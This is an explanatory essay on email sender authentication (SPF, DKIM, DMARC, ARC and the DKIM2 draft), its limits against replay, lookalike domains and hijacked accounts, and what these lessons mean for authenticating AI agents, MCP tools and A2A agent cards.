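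Web pages are harder to judge by reputation. A mail server receives mail from the same large senders thousands of times a day, while an agent comparing hotels might open thirty pages on sites it has never visited and will never visit again. If it refuses unknown sites, it excludes most small hotels, which are the honest newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model. If it accepts them, an attacker can register a new domain for every attack. A developer with millions of users could pool their agents' visits, as large email providers pool reports, and would then have a record for many more sites. The developer would still need to learn which visits ended badly, which users seldom notice. A site's good score is also weak evidence about a particular page if strangers can post reviews or comments there.

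A company can do the reverse of a blocklist and let its agents use only approved tools. The same rule would block too much legitimate mail for most inboxes, but an agent may need only twenty tools. The company can check who publishes each one, pin the version, and review every update before allowing it. New toolmakers then have to persuade each company to approve them. That is a heavy burden, but a reasonable one when a single bad tool can empty an account.

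An approved list also makes the publishers on it more attractive targets. O'Reilly told 404 Media that someone who takes over an established developer's account inherits its downloads, stars and reputation. Reviewing updates therefore matters most for the publishers a company has trusted longest, whose updates people are least likely to read.

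## Proving which domain sent an email

A domain's reputation helps a mail server only if the server can tell which messages came from that domain. Mail operators now use three protocols to check. With SPF, a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, it signs the content of a message. DMARC ties both checks to the domain in the From line, which the recipient sees.

Developers began work on SPF in 2003. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, traces SPF's idea of checking a sender's address against a DNS record to mailing-list messages by David Green and by Paul Vixie, who had helped start the first blocklist. Yahoo developed a signing system called DomainKeys around the same time. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Allman, Callas and colleagues, 2007) replaced it with DKIM, which engineers from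 Yahoo, Cisco, Sendmail and PGP designed together. An industry group that included Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, PayPal and Bank of America introduced DMARC in 2012.

### SPF and the list of permitted servers

Suppose a bank owns the domain bank.example and sends mail from two servers. It publishes this SPF record in DNS under its domain name:

```
v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 ip4:192.0.2.11 -all
```

The first term marks the text as an SPF record. The next two give the addresses of the bank's servers, and "all" matches every address.

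When a machine connects and gives alerts@bank.example as the envelope sender, the receiving server looks up the SPF record for bank.example. It compares the machine's IP address with each term from left to right and stops at the first match. A connection from 192.0.2.11 matches the second address, so SPF passes. A connection from 203.0.113.66 matches only "all", and the minus sign before "all" means SPF fails. The server can finish this check before it receives any of the message's content.

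Other signs give weaker results. If an owner writes "~all", unlisted machines get a softfail, which means they probably lack permission, and a server shouldn't reject a message for that alone. With "?all" the result is neutral, and the server has to treat the message as if the domain had no SPF record. Kitterman explains that harsher treatment would discourage owners from trying SPF. A domain that never sends mail can publish just "v=spf1 -all".

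Many organisations send some of their mail through other companies. If the bank adds "include:mailer.example" to its record, the receiving server also evaluates the record of mailer.example. A pass there counts as a match, while a fail only means that this term doesn't match and the server goes on to the bank's next term. Kitterman concedes that "include" was a poor name and suggests "if-match" would have been better.

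Each "include" requires the receiving server to do a DNS lookup, and the other company's record may contain more includes. An attacker could publish a record full of references to a victim's domain and send mail to thousands of servers, which would then flood the victim with lookups. SPF therefore allows at most ten terms that need lookups in one evaluation, counting those in the included records. Plain IP addresses don't count. An evaluation that exceeds the limit returns a permanent error.

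An honest company can run into this limit by accident. Suppose it uses four mail services, and each service's record contains two terms that need lookups. When a message comes from the fourth service, the server first uses three lookups on each of the other three, nine in all. The "include" for the fourth service is the tenth, and the first lookup inside that service's record is one too many. Mail from the first three services can pass while mail from the fourth gets an error, even though the fourth service's record is correct. The company could list IP addresses instead, but it would have to edit its record whenever a service changed servers.

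### DKIM and the signed message

DKIM uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key in DNS. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only someone with the private key can make one. A signed message from the bank has an extra header line like this, with the long values shortened:

```
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; d=bank.example; s=mailer2026;
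  h=from:to:subject:date; bh=(hash of the body); b=(signature)
```

To sign a message, the server first computes a hash of the body, a short value that changes if the text changes, and stores it in the "bh" field. It then computes a second hash over the header lines named in "h", which must include the From line, and the DKIM-Signature line itself, with the "b" field still empty. It signs this second hash with the private key and puts the resulting signature in "b". Because the DKIM-Signature line already contains the hash of the body, this one signature protects both the body and the chosen header lines.

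The receiving server finds the public key by combining "s" and "d" into the name mailer2026._domainkey.bank.example. DNS returns a record like this:

```
v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=(public key)
```

The server recomputes both hashes from the message it received. If the body hash matches "bh" and the signature is valid for the second hash, DKIM passes for bank.example.

The value in "s" is called a selector, and it lets one domain use many keys. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) suggests naming selectors after offices, dates or individual users. A domain can also use selectors to delegate signing. The bank can give a mailing company its own key under "mailer2026" and end the arrangement by deleting that one record, without changing the keys on the bank's own servers.

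Earlier signing systems such as S/MIME depended on certificate authorities, companies that vouch for who owns a key. DKIM avoids this because the receiving server gets the key straight from the signer's domain. A new business can start signing without asking anyone for approval, and people can still write to strangers without an introduction. Spammers can set up DKIM for their own domains just as easily.

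A passing DKIM check shows that someone with a key for bank.example signed the message and that the hashed parts haven't changed since. Crocker and colleagues state that it shows nothing else about the message's integrity. The signature doesn't cover the envelope, which is why the replay attack mentioned earlier works. A failed check is weak evidence of forgery, because a mailing list that adds a footer breaks the signature on a legitimate message, so DKIM doesn't require servers to reject mail whose signature fails.

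### Two names the recipient never sees

SPF authenticates the domain in the envelope, and DKIM authenticates the domain in the "d" field. Recipients normally don't see either domain, and neither protocol requires the domain it authenticates to match the one in the From line.

A forger can therefore register forger.example, publish an SPF record that lists their own server, and sign mail with their own DKIM key. The message passes both checks even if its From line reads alerts@bank.example. The checks correctly verify forger.example, but the recipient sees only the bank's name. Kitterman warned that SPF could give users false confidence unless they or their email program noticed the mismatch.

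DMARC closes this gap by starting from the From line. It uses that line because users rely on it to identify the sender, and because it is the only line identifying the sender that every message must have. In *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, Herr and Levine (2026) acknowledge that the choice looks strange, since the From line has always been easy to forge. DMARC's designers considered also checking the Sender line, which mailing lists can use to show that they have passed a message on. They decided against it because email programs treat that line inconsistently, so a forger could have satisfied the check with a name the user never saw.

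### Identifier alignment

To use DMARC, the bank publishes a record in DNS under the name _dmarc.bank.example:

```
v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@bank.example
```

The receiving server takes the domain from the From line and looks up this record. It then runs SPF and DKIM, notes which domains passed, and compares each of them with the domain in the From line. DMARC calls a match identifier alignment. The whole rule fits in one line:

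DMARC passes if (SPF passes and its domain aligns) or (DKIM passes and its domain aligns)

One aligned pass is enough. If a message has several DKIM signatures, any one of them can supply it.

The owner chooses between two kinds of alignment. Strict alignment requires identical domains. Relaxed alignment, the default, requires only that both belong to the same organisational domain, which is normally the name that the organisation registered. This is how the two apply to a message with bank.example in its From line:

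| Domain that passed SPF or DKIM | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| bank.example | Aligned | Aligned |
| bounces.bank.example | Aligned | Not aligned |
| mailer.example | Not aligned | Not aligned |

Herr and Levine report that nearly all domain owners find relaxed alignment sufficient. But unlike strict alignment, it lets anyone who controls one subdomain send mail in the name of the whole organisation. If the bank lets an advertising agency manage the DNS records for promo.bank.example, the agency can publish an SPF record there and send mail from alerts@bank.example that passes DMARC.

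### A bank that uses a mailing company

Suppose the bank hires a mailing company to send its account notices. The company puts its own domain in the envelope so that error reports come back to it and it can remove dead addresses from the list. It signs each message with the key that the bank gave it. A message then reaches the receiving server with these details:

- The connection comes from 198.51.100.25, one of the company's servers.
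- The envelope sender is bounce-4417@mailer.example.
- The From line is alerts@bank.example.
- The DKIM signature names bank.example and the selector mailer2026.

For SPF, the server looks up the record of mailer.example and finds 198.51.100.25 on the list. SPF passes, but for mailer.example, which doesn't align with bank.example. For DKIM, the server fetches the key from the bank's DNS and finds that the signature is valid. DKIM passes for bank.example, which matches the From line exactly, so DMARC passes.

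Without the bank's signature, this legitimate message would have failed. It would also fail if something changed the signed text in transit, because SPF can't serve as a backup here. The bank can make SPF a backup by having the company use an envelope address at bounces.bank.example and publishing an SPF record for that subdomain that lists the company's servers. Both checks would then align under relaxed alignment, and Herr and Levine recommend that domain owners use both.

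### A forger who uses the bank's name

Suppose a forger uses a server at 203.0.113.66 to send a message with alerts@bank.example in the From line. The forger has no access to the bank's DNS or its private keys. The table shows four ways to try it.

| What the forger does | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts bank.example in the envelope and doesn't sign | Fails, because the server isn't on the bank's list | No signature | Fails |
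| Puts forger.example in the envelope and signs as forger.example | Passes for forger.example, not aligned | Passes for forger.example, not aligned | Fails |
| Puts forger.example in the envelope and signs as bank.example with a made-up key | Passes for forger.example, not aligned | Fails, because the signature doesn't fit the bank's public key | Fails |
| Puts forger.example in the envelope and copies a signature from a real bank message onto new text | Passes for forger.example, not aligned | Fails, because the hashes don't match the new text | Fails |

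The second attempt got past SPF and DKIM when servers used them without DMARC. The forger could also register a domain that looks like the real one, which DMARC doesn't prevent.

The forger may do better by becoming another customer of the mailing company. If the company's software let one customer sign with another's key, the forged message would pass. The SPF backup carries a similar risk, because the company's servers are now on the list for bounces.bank.example and SPF can't distinguish between customers using the same server. The company therefore has to stop its customers from using each other's addresses.

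Many SPF records are also far too broad. According to Herr and Levine, many owners listed very large ranges of addresses because receivers long enforced SPF loosely. Anyone who can send from an address in those ranges can get an aligned pass. The working group that revised DMARC considered dropping SPF but couldn't agree. Instead, an owner can put a question mark before a doubtful source in the SPF record. This makes the result for that source neutral, so DMARC doesn't count it as a pass.

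### What the owner asks receivers to do

The "p" field of the DMARC record contains the owner's policy for messages that fail. It has three possible values:

- With "none", the owner expresses no preference.
- With "quarantine", the owner considers such messages suspicious. Receivers usually put them in the spam folder.
- With "reject", the owner considers a failure a clear sign that the sender had no right to use the domain.

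If the bank has published a "reject" policy, the receiving server can refuse the forged message while the forger's machine is still connected. This is better than accepting the message and returning an error report later, because the report would go to the envelope address, which may belong to someone uninvolved.

The policy is a request, and the receiver makes the final decision. Some legitimate messages fail DMARC, especially those that pass through mailing lists, so Herr and Levine say that a receiver must not reject a message solely because of a "reject" policy. Without other evidence, it should treat the message as if the policy were "quarantine". They also admit that few receivers take such precautions and that their advice is unlikely to change this.

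The right policy depends on how people use the domain. A domain that sends only account notices can use "reject" fairly safely, as long as it signs everything with DKIM. SPF alone isn't enough, because some customers have their mail forwarded from another address, and the forwarding server isn't on the domain's list of approved servers. A company whose employees write to mailing lists from the same domain should generally not publish "reject".

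### Reports and forgotten mail systems

Before DMARC, a domain owner who wanted receivers to reject unauthenticated mail risked losing legitimate mail from any system the owner had forgotten to authenticate. A large organisation may send mail from hundreds of places, including old servers, branch offices and outside services that one department hired years ago, and nobody has a complete list.

DMARC addresses this with aggregate reports. The "rua" field gives an address for them, and participating receivers should send a report at least once a day. A report groups messages that used the domain by the IP address they came from and gives the results of the checks. The bank's first report might contain these figures, invented here as an illustration:

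| Sending address | Messages | SPF aligned | DKIM aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198.51.100.25 | 41,200 | No | Yes |
| 192.0.2.10 | 8,900 | Yes | Yes |
| 192.0.2.77 | 310 | No | No |
| 203.0.113.66 | 5,600 | No | No |

The first two rows are the mailing company and one of the bank's own servers. The other two both fail every check, so a receiver has no good way to tell them apart. But the bank can look up 192.0.2.77 and find that it is an old machine in a branch office that sends appointment reminders. The bank doesn't recognize the last address. If the bank had asked receivers to reject failing mail on the first day, its customers would have stopped getting the reminders, and the bank might not have found out until they missed their appointments.

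For this reason, owners usually start with "p=none", which leaves delivery unchanged but still produces reports. They fix each legitimate source that fails and move to a stricter policy once only forgeries fail. Herr and Levine warn that this can take many months because some systems rarely send mail. If a domain's users might post to mailing lists, its owner should spend at least a month on "none" and at least another month on "quarantine" before considering "reject".

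Reports are incomplete. Receivers don't have to send them, and some decline because of the cost or their users' privacy. A strict SPF record can also hide a forgotten system. If a server refuses a connection because SPF fails, it never receives the From line, so it can't determine which domain's DMARC record applies, and the message appears in no report.

Owners can also request failure reports, which describe individual messages that failed. These reports would help most in diagnosing a fault, but most receivers refuse to send them because they can contain private correspondence.

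### The 2026 standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets most internet standards, publishes them in numbered documents called RFCs. The 2015 DMARC specification, RFC 7489, came from the industry group and was only informational, not a standard. In May 2026 the IETF replaced it with its own version, and the RFC Editor (2026) announced RFC 9989 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of a formal internet standard. RFC 9989 defines the protocol, RFC 9990 covers aggregate reports and RFC 9991 covers failure reports.

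The largest technical change is in how a receiver finds the organisational domain for relaxed alignment. Counting the parts of a name doesn't work, because example.com and co.uk both have two parts, but only example.com belongs with all its subdomains to a single owner. Receivers used to consult a public list of suffixes such as co.uk, but the old specification didn't define which list to use or how often to update it, so two receivers could find different organisational domains for the same name.

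Receivers now search DNS itself. For a message from uk.bank.example, the server looks for DMARC records at _dmarc.uk.bank.example, then _dmarc.bank.example, then _dmarc.example. It normally takes the shortest name that has a record, which here is bank.example. The registry that runs a shared suffix can mark its own record with "psd=y", so that receivers don't mistake all the domains below it for one organisation. The search stops after eight lookups so that an attacker can't overload the receiver by sending mail from names with hundreds of parts.

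The new version also has a field, "np", for subdomains that don't exist. The bank can use it to ask receiving servers to reject mail from an invented name such as security.bank.example, even while the bank is still testing its real subdomains.

Another change removed the "pct" field, which was supposed to let owners apply a policy to, say, 10 per cent of failing messages and increase the share gradually. In practice, receivers applied only the values 0 and 100 reliably. Some mailing lists and mail providers had started to treat 0 as a signal to rewrite the From line so that messages wouldn't fail later, and owners found this useful for testing. The new "t" field keeps those two settings as a test mode that is on or off. In test mode, an owner who has published "reject" asks receivers to apply "quarantine" instead.

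Most domain owners don't need to do anything. *DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security*, by the Dutch domain registry SIDN, says that most existing DMARC records will keep working. Testing tools still needed updating, and SIDN noted that the checker on the Dutch site Internet.nl would still mark some valid new records as faulty.

### What a pass means

A DMARC pass confirms that the owner of the domain in the From line authorised the message's use of that domain, so the receiving server can apply the domain's reputation to the message. It doesn't identify which person at the organisation wrote the message, because the checks cover only the part of the address after the @ sign.

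A pass also doesn't show that the sender has good intentions. A spammer who registers a new domain and sets up its records correctly passes every check under that name. Herr and Levine state that a pass "does not carry an explicit or implicit value assertion" about the message or the domain's owner, and that a receiver may still reject a message that passes.

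## What authentication left unsolved in email

Even when domain owners and receiving servers use DMARC correctly, it passes some fraudulent messages and fails some legitimate ones. DMARC checks only that a domain's owner authorised the message, and a criminal may own the domain or have broken into an account there. Legitimate mail can fail because forwarding services and mailing lists change a message or its route after the author sends it. Engineers have spent about ten years trying to repair forwarding. Their latest attempt, DKIM2, would also make it harder to resend someone else's signed message in bulk.

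### Fraud that passes every check

DMARC stops people from forging an exact domain, but the IETF's 2026 standard states that it "does not address the use of visually similar domain names". A forger who can't use bank.example can register bank-alerts.example, or a name with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. Mail from these domains can pass every check, because the checks only compare the domains in the message with each other. The reader still has to compare them with the name they remember.

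The From line also has a part that DMARC ignores completely:

```
From: "Example Bank" <k7731@forger.example>
```

The words in quotation marks are the display name. The sender can put anything there, including a different email address such as alerts@bank.example. Many email programs, especially on phones, show only the display name until the reader taps it. DMARC checks forger.example, and the message passes. The standard excludes display-name attacks, content analysis, and the authentication of anything other than a domain.

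A hijacked account is harder still to detect. Suppose a criminal steals the password of an employee at a supplier. The criminal can read old invoices, wait for a real payment to fall due, and reply in the same conversation with new bank details. The supplier's own server sends the message and signs it with the supplier's key. These are four ways to get a false invoice to a customer of supplier.example, which has a "reject" policy:

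| What the criminal does | From line | DMARC |
|---|---|---|
| Forges the supplier's domain from another server | accounts@supplier.example | Fails |
| Registers a lookalike domain | accounts@supp1ier.example | Passes |
| Copies the supplier's name into the display name | "Supplier Ltd" <hart@forger.example> | Passes |
| Breaks into the supplier's account | accounts@supplier.example | Passes |

Reputation can help against lookalike and unrelated domains, as it does against spammers who authenticate their own domains, but not when the supplier's real account has been hijacked. In that case, the customer's best protection is to phone the supplier on a number from an old contract before paying.

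### The cost of business email compromise

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier, an executive or a colleague, or takes over that person's account, and gets someone to send money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counted 24,768 complaints from the public about this fraud in 2025, with losses of about $3.05 billion. Only investment fraud cost more. In 2024 there were 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion in losses, according to Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*.

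The average loss was about $123,000 per complaint. For the much larger category of phishing and spoofing, it was about $1,100.

Nobody can tell from these totals how much of the loss authentication could have prevented, because the FBI sorts complaints by type of crime and not by how the criminal sent the email. DMARC doesn't stop email from hijacked accounts or lookalike domains. It could have stopped only the cases in which someone forged an exact domain and the domain's owner or the receiving server wasn't enforcing a policy. Some of those criminals would then have switched to a lookalike domain, which would have reduced the savings. To illustrate with invented fractions, if a quarter of the losses came from exact forgeries and half of those frauds would have worked just as well from a lookalike, full use of DMARC would have saved an eighth of the total, or about $380 million.

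### How honest mail fails

Bob's old university forwards mail sent to his address there to his mailbox at mail.example. When his bank writes to the university address, the university's server forwards the message but keeps the bank's envelope sender. That server isn't listed in the bank's SPF record, so SPF fails. The bank can't fix this by listing forwarders, because it doesn't know which ones its customers use. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) calls this a structural gap in DMARC.

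The bank's DKIM signature may still authenticate the message if the university's server changes nothing the signature covers. But some forwarding systems re-encode the text or add a notice, which can invalidate the signature.

Mailing lists usually break both checks. Suppose Alice, at company.example, posts to a gardening list at lists.example. The list software adds "[Garden]" to the subject and a two-line unsubscribe footer to the body, so the message no longer matches what Alice's server signed, and DKIM fails. The list uses its own envelope sender, so SPF passes for lists.example, which doesn't align with the company.example in Alice's From line. If her company has a "reject" policy, some subscribers' servers will refuse her post. The list software may then treat those subscribers' addresses as dead and unsubscribe them.

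### Workarounds and what they cost

A forwarder can replace the envelope sender with an address of its own. SPF then passes for the forwarder's domain, but that domain doesn't match the one in the From header, so the SPF result doesn't help the message pass DMARC. Any spam the forwarder relays for its users can also damage its own reputation.

If a mailing list stops changing messages, Alice's signature survives, but subscribers lose the unsubscribe link and the subject tag they sort by.

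Many lists rewrite the From line instead:

```
From: "Alice Moss via Garden" <garden@lists.example>
```

DMARC now passes for lists.example. But subscribers no longer see Alice's address, and a private reply to her can go to the whole list. DMARC also authenticates only the list. Alice's name is now in the display name, which anyone can fake, so people learn to rely on the part of the From line that DMARC doesn't protect.

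Receivers can also keep their own lists of forwarders whose authentication failures they will excuse. But each receiver must then learn about thousands of forwarders itself, and a spammer who gets mail through an excused forwarder escapes the check.

### ARC and the value of a forwarder's word

*The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* (Andersen, Long and colleagues, 2019) defines an experimental protocol that lets each server record whether a message passed authentication before the server changed it. When Alice's post arrives, the list's server finds that DKIM passes for company.example. It records that result in a header line, adds its footer, and signs both the changed message and the record. Any later forwarder adds its own record and signature in the same way. Bob's server can then check the chain and see that, according to lists.example, the original message was authentic.

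The signatures prove only that lists.example made this statement. A spammer can write a message in the bank's name, attach a record stating that DKIM passed for bank.example, and sign the record correctly as forger.example. That chain is as valid as the honest one. Bob's server can tell them apart only if it has a way to determine which intermediaries report truthfully, and ARC doesn't provide one.

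In their account of the experiment, Adams and Levine state this lesson in a heading, "Signatures Are Not Trust". Building a reputation for every intermediary took substantial resources, and in ten years nobody did it for the internet as a whole. Different receivers therefore treated the same chain differently. Attackers also gained a reason to send their mail through any intermediary that receivers trusted, or to imitate one.

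Another weakness of ARC was that a server could report that the message had changed, but not how. Bob's server couldn't tell whether the list had added a footer or replaced Alice's advice on tomatoes with an advertisement. In April 2026 Adams and Levine proposed that the IETF declare ARC "Historic" and that operators stop relying on it between organisations. Moccia (2026) notes in *A Deployment Profile for DKIM2 via Milter Interface* that Google and Microsoft both built ARC into their mail systems, so lack of support from large companies doesn't explain its failure.

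### One signature, a million recipients

DKIM is also vulnerable to replay. Its signature doesn't cover the envelope, so anyone who has a signed message can resend it unchanged to other addresses, and the signature will still be valid.

A spammer opens an account at a large webmail provider and sends one advertisement to another address of their own. The provider signs it with DKIM. The spammer copies the signed message from that mailbox and sends it to a million people from rented servers. SPF doesn't help the spammer, since these aren't the provider's servers, but DMARC needs only one aligned pass, and the signature provides it. The receiving servers then judge the message by the provider's reputation. The provider may limit new accounts to a few hundred messages a day, but that doesn't stop the spammer, because the account sent only one message through the provider.

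The visible To line of a replayed message may still contain the spammer's own address. Receivers can't treat that as proof of replay, because blind copies and many mailing-list posts also carry the recipient's address only in the envelope. *DKIM2* (Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, 2025) explains that a replayed message looks as if its author had sent a blind copy to every victim. Receivers can't simply refuse repeated messages either, since a shop's newsletter also arrives in thousands of identical copies.

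In April 2025 Nick Johnson, the lead developer of the Ethereum Name Service, published a replayed message he had received. It was a warning, sent from a Google address with a valid Google signature, that a subpoena required Google to hand over the contents of his account. The attackers had registered an app with Google and used the text of this warning as the app's name. When they gave the app access to a Google account they had created under their own domain, Google automatically sent that account a signed security alert containing the app's name. The attackers then passed the alert on to Johnson. Gmail showed no warning and grouped the message with his real security alerts. Its link led to a fake support page on Google's free website service.

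Google had signed that alert for a single recipient, but the signature did not specify the recipient. Designers of agent protocols can avoid this mistake by including the recipient in the signed data.

### How DKIM2 records the route

*DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) describes a system in which the email author's server signs the envelope sender and recipient along with the message. A server that forwards the message to a new address adds another signature with the new sender and recipient. If it also changes the message, it adds a "recipe", a set of instructions for restoring the previous version.

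Alice's post to the gardening list shows how the parts fit together. Her message is twelve lines long and has the subject "Tomato blight". Her company's server adds these two header lines, given here with the encoded values written out and the long ones described:

```
Message-Instance: m=1; h=(hashes of the message)
DKIM2-Signature: i=1; m=1; t=(time of signing);
  mf=<alice@company.example>; rt=<garden@lists.example>;
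  d=company.example; s=(signature)
```

The "m" field numbers the versions of the message, and "i" numbers the signatures. The "mf" field contains the envelope sender, "rt" contains the envelope recipient, and "d" is the signing domain, as in the original DKIM.

The list's server checks all this, then adds "[Garden]" to the subject and its two-line footer. For Bob's copy, it adds two more header lines:

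```
Message-Instance: m=2; r=(recipe); h=(hashes of the new version)
DKIM2-Signature: i=2; m=2; t=(time of signing);
  mf=<bounces@lists.example>; rt=<bob@mail.example>;
  d=lists.example; f=exploded; s=(signature)
```

The word "exploded" tells receivers that the list has sent this message to more than one address. If the subject and the footer are the only changes, the recipe is short:

```
{"h": {"subject": [{"d": ["Tomato blight"]}]},
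 "b": [{"c": [1, 12]}]}
```

The first line gives the old subject. The second says to copy lines 1 to 12 of the body, which leaves out the footer.

Bob's server first compares the addresses given during the connection with those in the newer signature. The list's server gave bounces@lists.example as the envelope sender and bob@mail.example as the recipient, and both match exactly. Bob's server then fetches the key for lists.example from DNS, finds that the signature is valid, and checks that the hashes for version 2 match the message it received. Finally, it compares the two signatures and confirms that Alice's server addressed the message to lists.example, the same domain that sent it on.

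Next, Bob's server applies the recipe. The result matches the hashes for version 1, and the signature from company.example is valid for that version. The From line still contains alice@company.example, which matches the domain that signed first. The server can now identify what Alice wrote and exactly what the list added, and the list didn't have to rewrite her From line.

The draft also changes where error reports go. If Bob's server accepts the post but later can't deliver it, the server sends the report to the list's server, which actually sent the message. Today such reports often go to people whose addresses a spammer has forged.

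### What happens to a replay

Suppose a spammer gets webmail.example to sign an advertisement addressed to drop@forger.example, then sends copies to strangers. The recipient in each new envelope doesn't match the signed one, so the check fails.

The spammer can get around this by adding a second signature as forger.example, with a new recipient for each copy. The signatures form an unbroken chain because webmail.example did send the message to that domain. Each copy can therefore pass, but it now shows that forger.example forwarded it. Receivers can blame forger.example for that instead of attributing the whole message to the webmail provider. In the Google case, the attackers would have had to sign the alert with their own domain before Gmail would accept it as fully verified.

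A large provider can also look for replays by counting copies. If thousands of messages with the same original hashes and no "exploded" flag arrive through an intermediary, somebody is probably replaying them. If the spammer sets the flag, the provider can ask why an unknown domain is sending a webmail user's message to thousands of people. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that counting doesn't help a server that sees only one copy, so it will protect a small company less than it protects Gmail.

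Every signature expires 14 days after the server makes it. A spammer can send millions of messages in an hour, so that leaves plenty of time for a replay. The limit mainly helps providers that count copies, because they can delete their records after two weeks.

DKIM2 therefore doesn't remove the need for reputation, and a spammer can still use a new domain for each campaign. But DKIM2 gives the receiver better evidence than ARC did, because the receiver can check what an intermediary changed without having to trust the intermediary.

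The receiver still has to decide whether the change is acceptable. A dishonest mailing list could replace Alice's whole message, record the old text in a recipe, and pass verification. The draft states that the result doesn't show whether a declared change is harmless. A receiver could treat a two-line footer as normal and new bank details as suspicious, but it would have to judge the content to do so.

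### The dispute over recipes

Moccia, of the Italian company ITB.it, calls the signed sender and recipient "a genuine improvement" and thinks they are enough against the main threats, but objects to recipes for the message body. Universities, small internet providers and charities usually add new checks through a milter, a separate program that plugs into the mail server. SPF, DKIM and DMARC all spread this way. To write a recipe, a milter has to keep the message as it arrived and compare it with the version that leaves, which a different process may be handling. Operators with few engineers may put off adding this for years.

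Moccia also doubts that security gateways will supply recipes. Recipes matter most there because gateways remove attachments and rewrite links, altering messages more than anyone, but gateways are the least likely to record their changes. DKIM2 lets such a system write a "null recipe", which marks the earlier body as unrecoverable. Everyone would then have to support recipes, but only routes on which every server cooperates would benefit. Moccia raises privacy law as well, because a recipe that restores a deleted passage has to contain it, which could defeat the purpose of deleting it. The proposed solution was to make the signed route compulsory and body recipes optional.

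Gondwana and colleagues had argued for recipes a few months earlier. Under ARC, an intermediary could rewrite a message almost completely and still present it as the original, and after two sets of changes nobody could tell who had made which change. With a record of the changes, receivers can identify the server that made an unwanted one and leave the others alone. They expected gateways to be an exception, because a company hires its gateway under contract, so the company's own server can recognize the gateway and rely on it to have checked the earlier signatures.

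That answers part of the objection. An incoming gateway is normally the last stop before the company's own server, so a null recipe there does little harm unless someone forwards the message again. Mailing lists, where DMARC does the most damage to legitimate mail, make small changes that are easy to describe. ARC's history is also a reason to keep recipes, because without them a receiver must again judge an intermediary by its reputation alone. The software would still be just as hard for a small university to run. The draft of November 2026 keeps body recipes in the main protocol, and Moccia's proposal lapsed in October.

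### Still a draft

DKIM2 isn't a standard yet. The IETF's working group published its tenth draft on 1 November 2026 and is still changing how the protocol works. This draft added a record that lets a domain forbid its subdomains from signing for it. The draft expires in May 2027 unless the group replaces it or moves it forward.

Even a finished standard would take years to help. If a forwarder doesn't support DKIM2, it sends Bob's mail on to an address that no signature mentions. Gondwana and colleagues suggest that receivers keep track of which addresses forward to them and make allowances for that mail, and they expect strict rejection to become possible only as more servers upgrade. DMARC also needs an update, since the 2026 standard accepts passes only from SPF and the original DKIM, so Alice's post can pass DKIM2 and still fail DMARC.

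During the changeover to DKIM2, senders will have to sign messages with both DKIM and DKIM2, because many receivers will understand only DKIM. A spammer can then delete the DKIM2 lines from a message and replay it, because the DKIM signature doesn't specify a recipient. DKIM2 protects a provider's reputation only at receivers that know the provider uses it and reject the provider's mail when the DKIM2 signature is missing.

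## Authenticating agents, tools and their messages

Agent protocols are newer than email's, and their designers can still include protections that email had to add decades later. By the end of 2026, a tool could check which agent was calling it, an agent could check another agent's description of itself, and a website could recognise a bot by its signature. Most of these checks protect the recipient of an agent's request. The agent has fewer ways to check the reply, and the owner of an abused name has no standard equivalent of DMARC's policies and reports.

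### A token for the tool's server

Suppose Maya uses an AI agent that books trips, run by a company at trips.example. She wants a room at a hotel that offers a booking tool through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP's *Authorization* (2026), part of the standard's July revision, describes how the agent gets access through OAuth, the system behind web pages that ask whether an app may read your calendar.

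The agent's software sends a request without credentials. The hotel's server refuses it and directs the software to an authorisation server. The software opens a browser page there, where Maya signs in and approves the access. The authorisation server then issues a token, a string that the software must attach to every later request.

The software has to name the hotel's server when it asks for the token, and the hotel's server has to reject tokens meant for other servers. Otherwise a malicious tool could collect its users' tokens and use them to access another company's server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the tokens it receives on to other services. MCP tokens therefore specify their recipient, unlike DKIM signatures.

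But these are bearer tokens, so they work for anyone who holds them. A thief can write any request the token allows, and the server will treat it as the agent's. The standard recommends short-lived tokens to limit the damage from theft. The token also doesn't depend on the text of the request, so it can't show whether someone changed that text. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and tools that run on the user's computer normally get their credentials another way.

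The token that the agent sends to the server shows the hotel that Maya let this software make bookings, but it doesn't show the agent whether the hotel's reply is sound. HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, lets the agent verify which domain it is connected to and protects the reply in transit. This applies only to that connection, so if the agent passes the reply to another agent, nothing attached to the text shows where it came from.

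Email needed DKIM because most mail passes through several servers. An agent that calls the hotel directly has much less need for a signed reply. A signature becomes useful when a booking platform relays the reply, or when Maya and the hotel later disagree about the price. Even then, it wouldn't show that the reply is true or safe to obey.

### A signed card for the other agent

The hotel may offer an agent instead of a tool. Under A2A, whose first full version came out in March 2026, such an agent publishes an agent card. The card lists the agent's owner, its skills, the address to call and the credentials it requires. *Card Signing*, a guide to the agent-building framework AG2, explains that a forged card can send calls to another machine, drop the requirement for credentials, or advertise abilities the real agent lacks.

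The A2A specification lets the owner sign the card. The owner's software first puts the fields in a fixed order and removes unneeded spaces, so that everyone computes the signature over the same text. The signature's header names the algorithm and the key, and can include a web address for the public key. A client that receives the card prepares the text in the same way and checks the signature.

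Owners may sign cards and clients should verify the signatures, but neither is required. The verification steps also don't include checking that the key came from a domain belonging to the company named on the card. If a forger writes a card in the hotel's name, signs it with their own key, and gives an address at forger.example for that key, the signature will therefore be valid. A careful client would accept only keys from the hotel's domain or from a list it already trusts, which is the same idea as identifier alignment in DMARC.

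AGNTCY, a project that builds identity systems for agents, describes a signed "badge" in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). The badge contains the card and names the organisation behind it, but AGNTCY notes that a client still has to decide whether to trust the badge's issuer. The card and the badge describe the hotel's agent, and neither signature covers the messages that the agent later sends.

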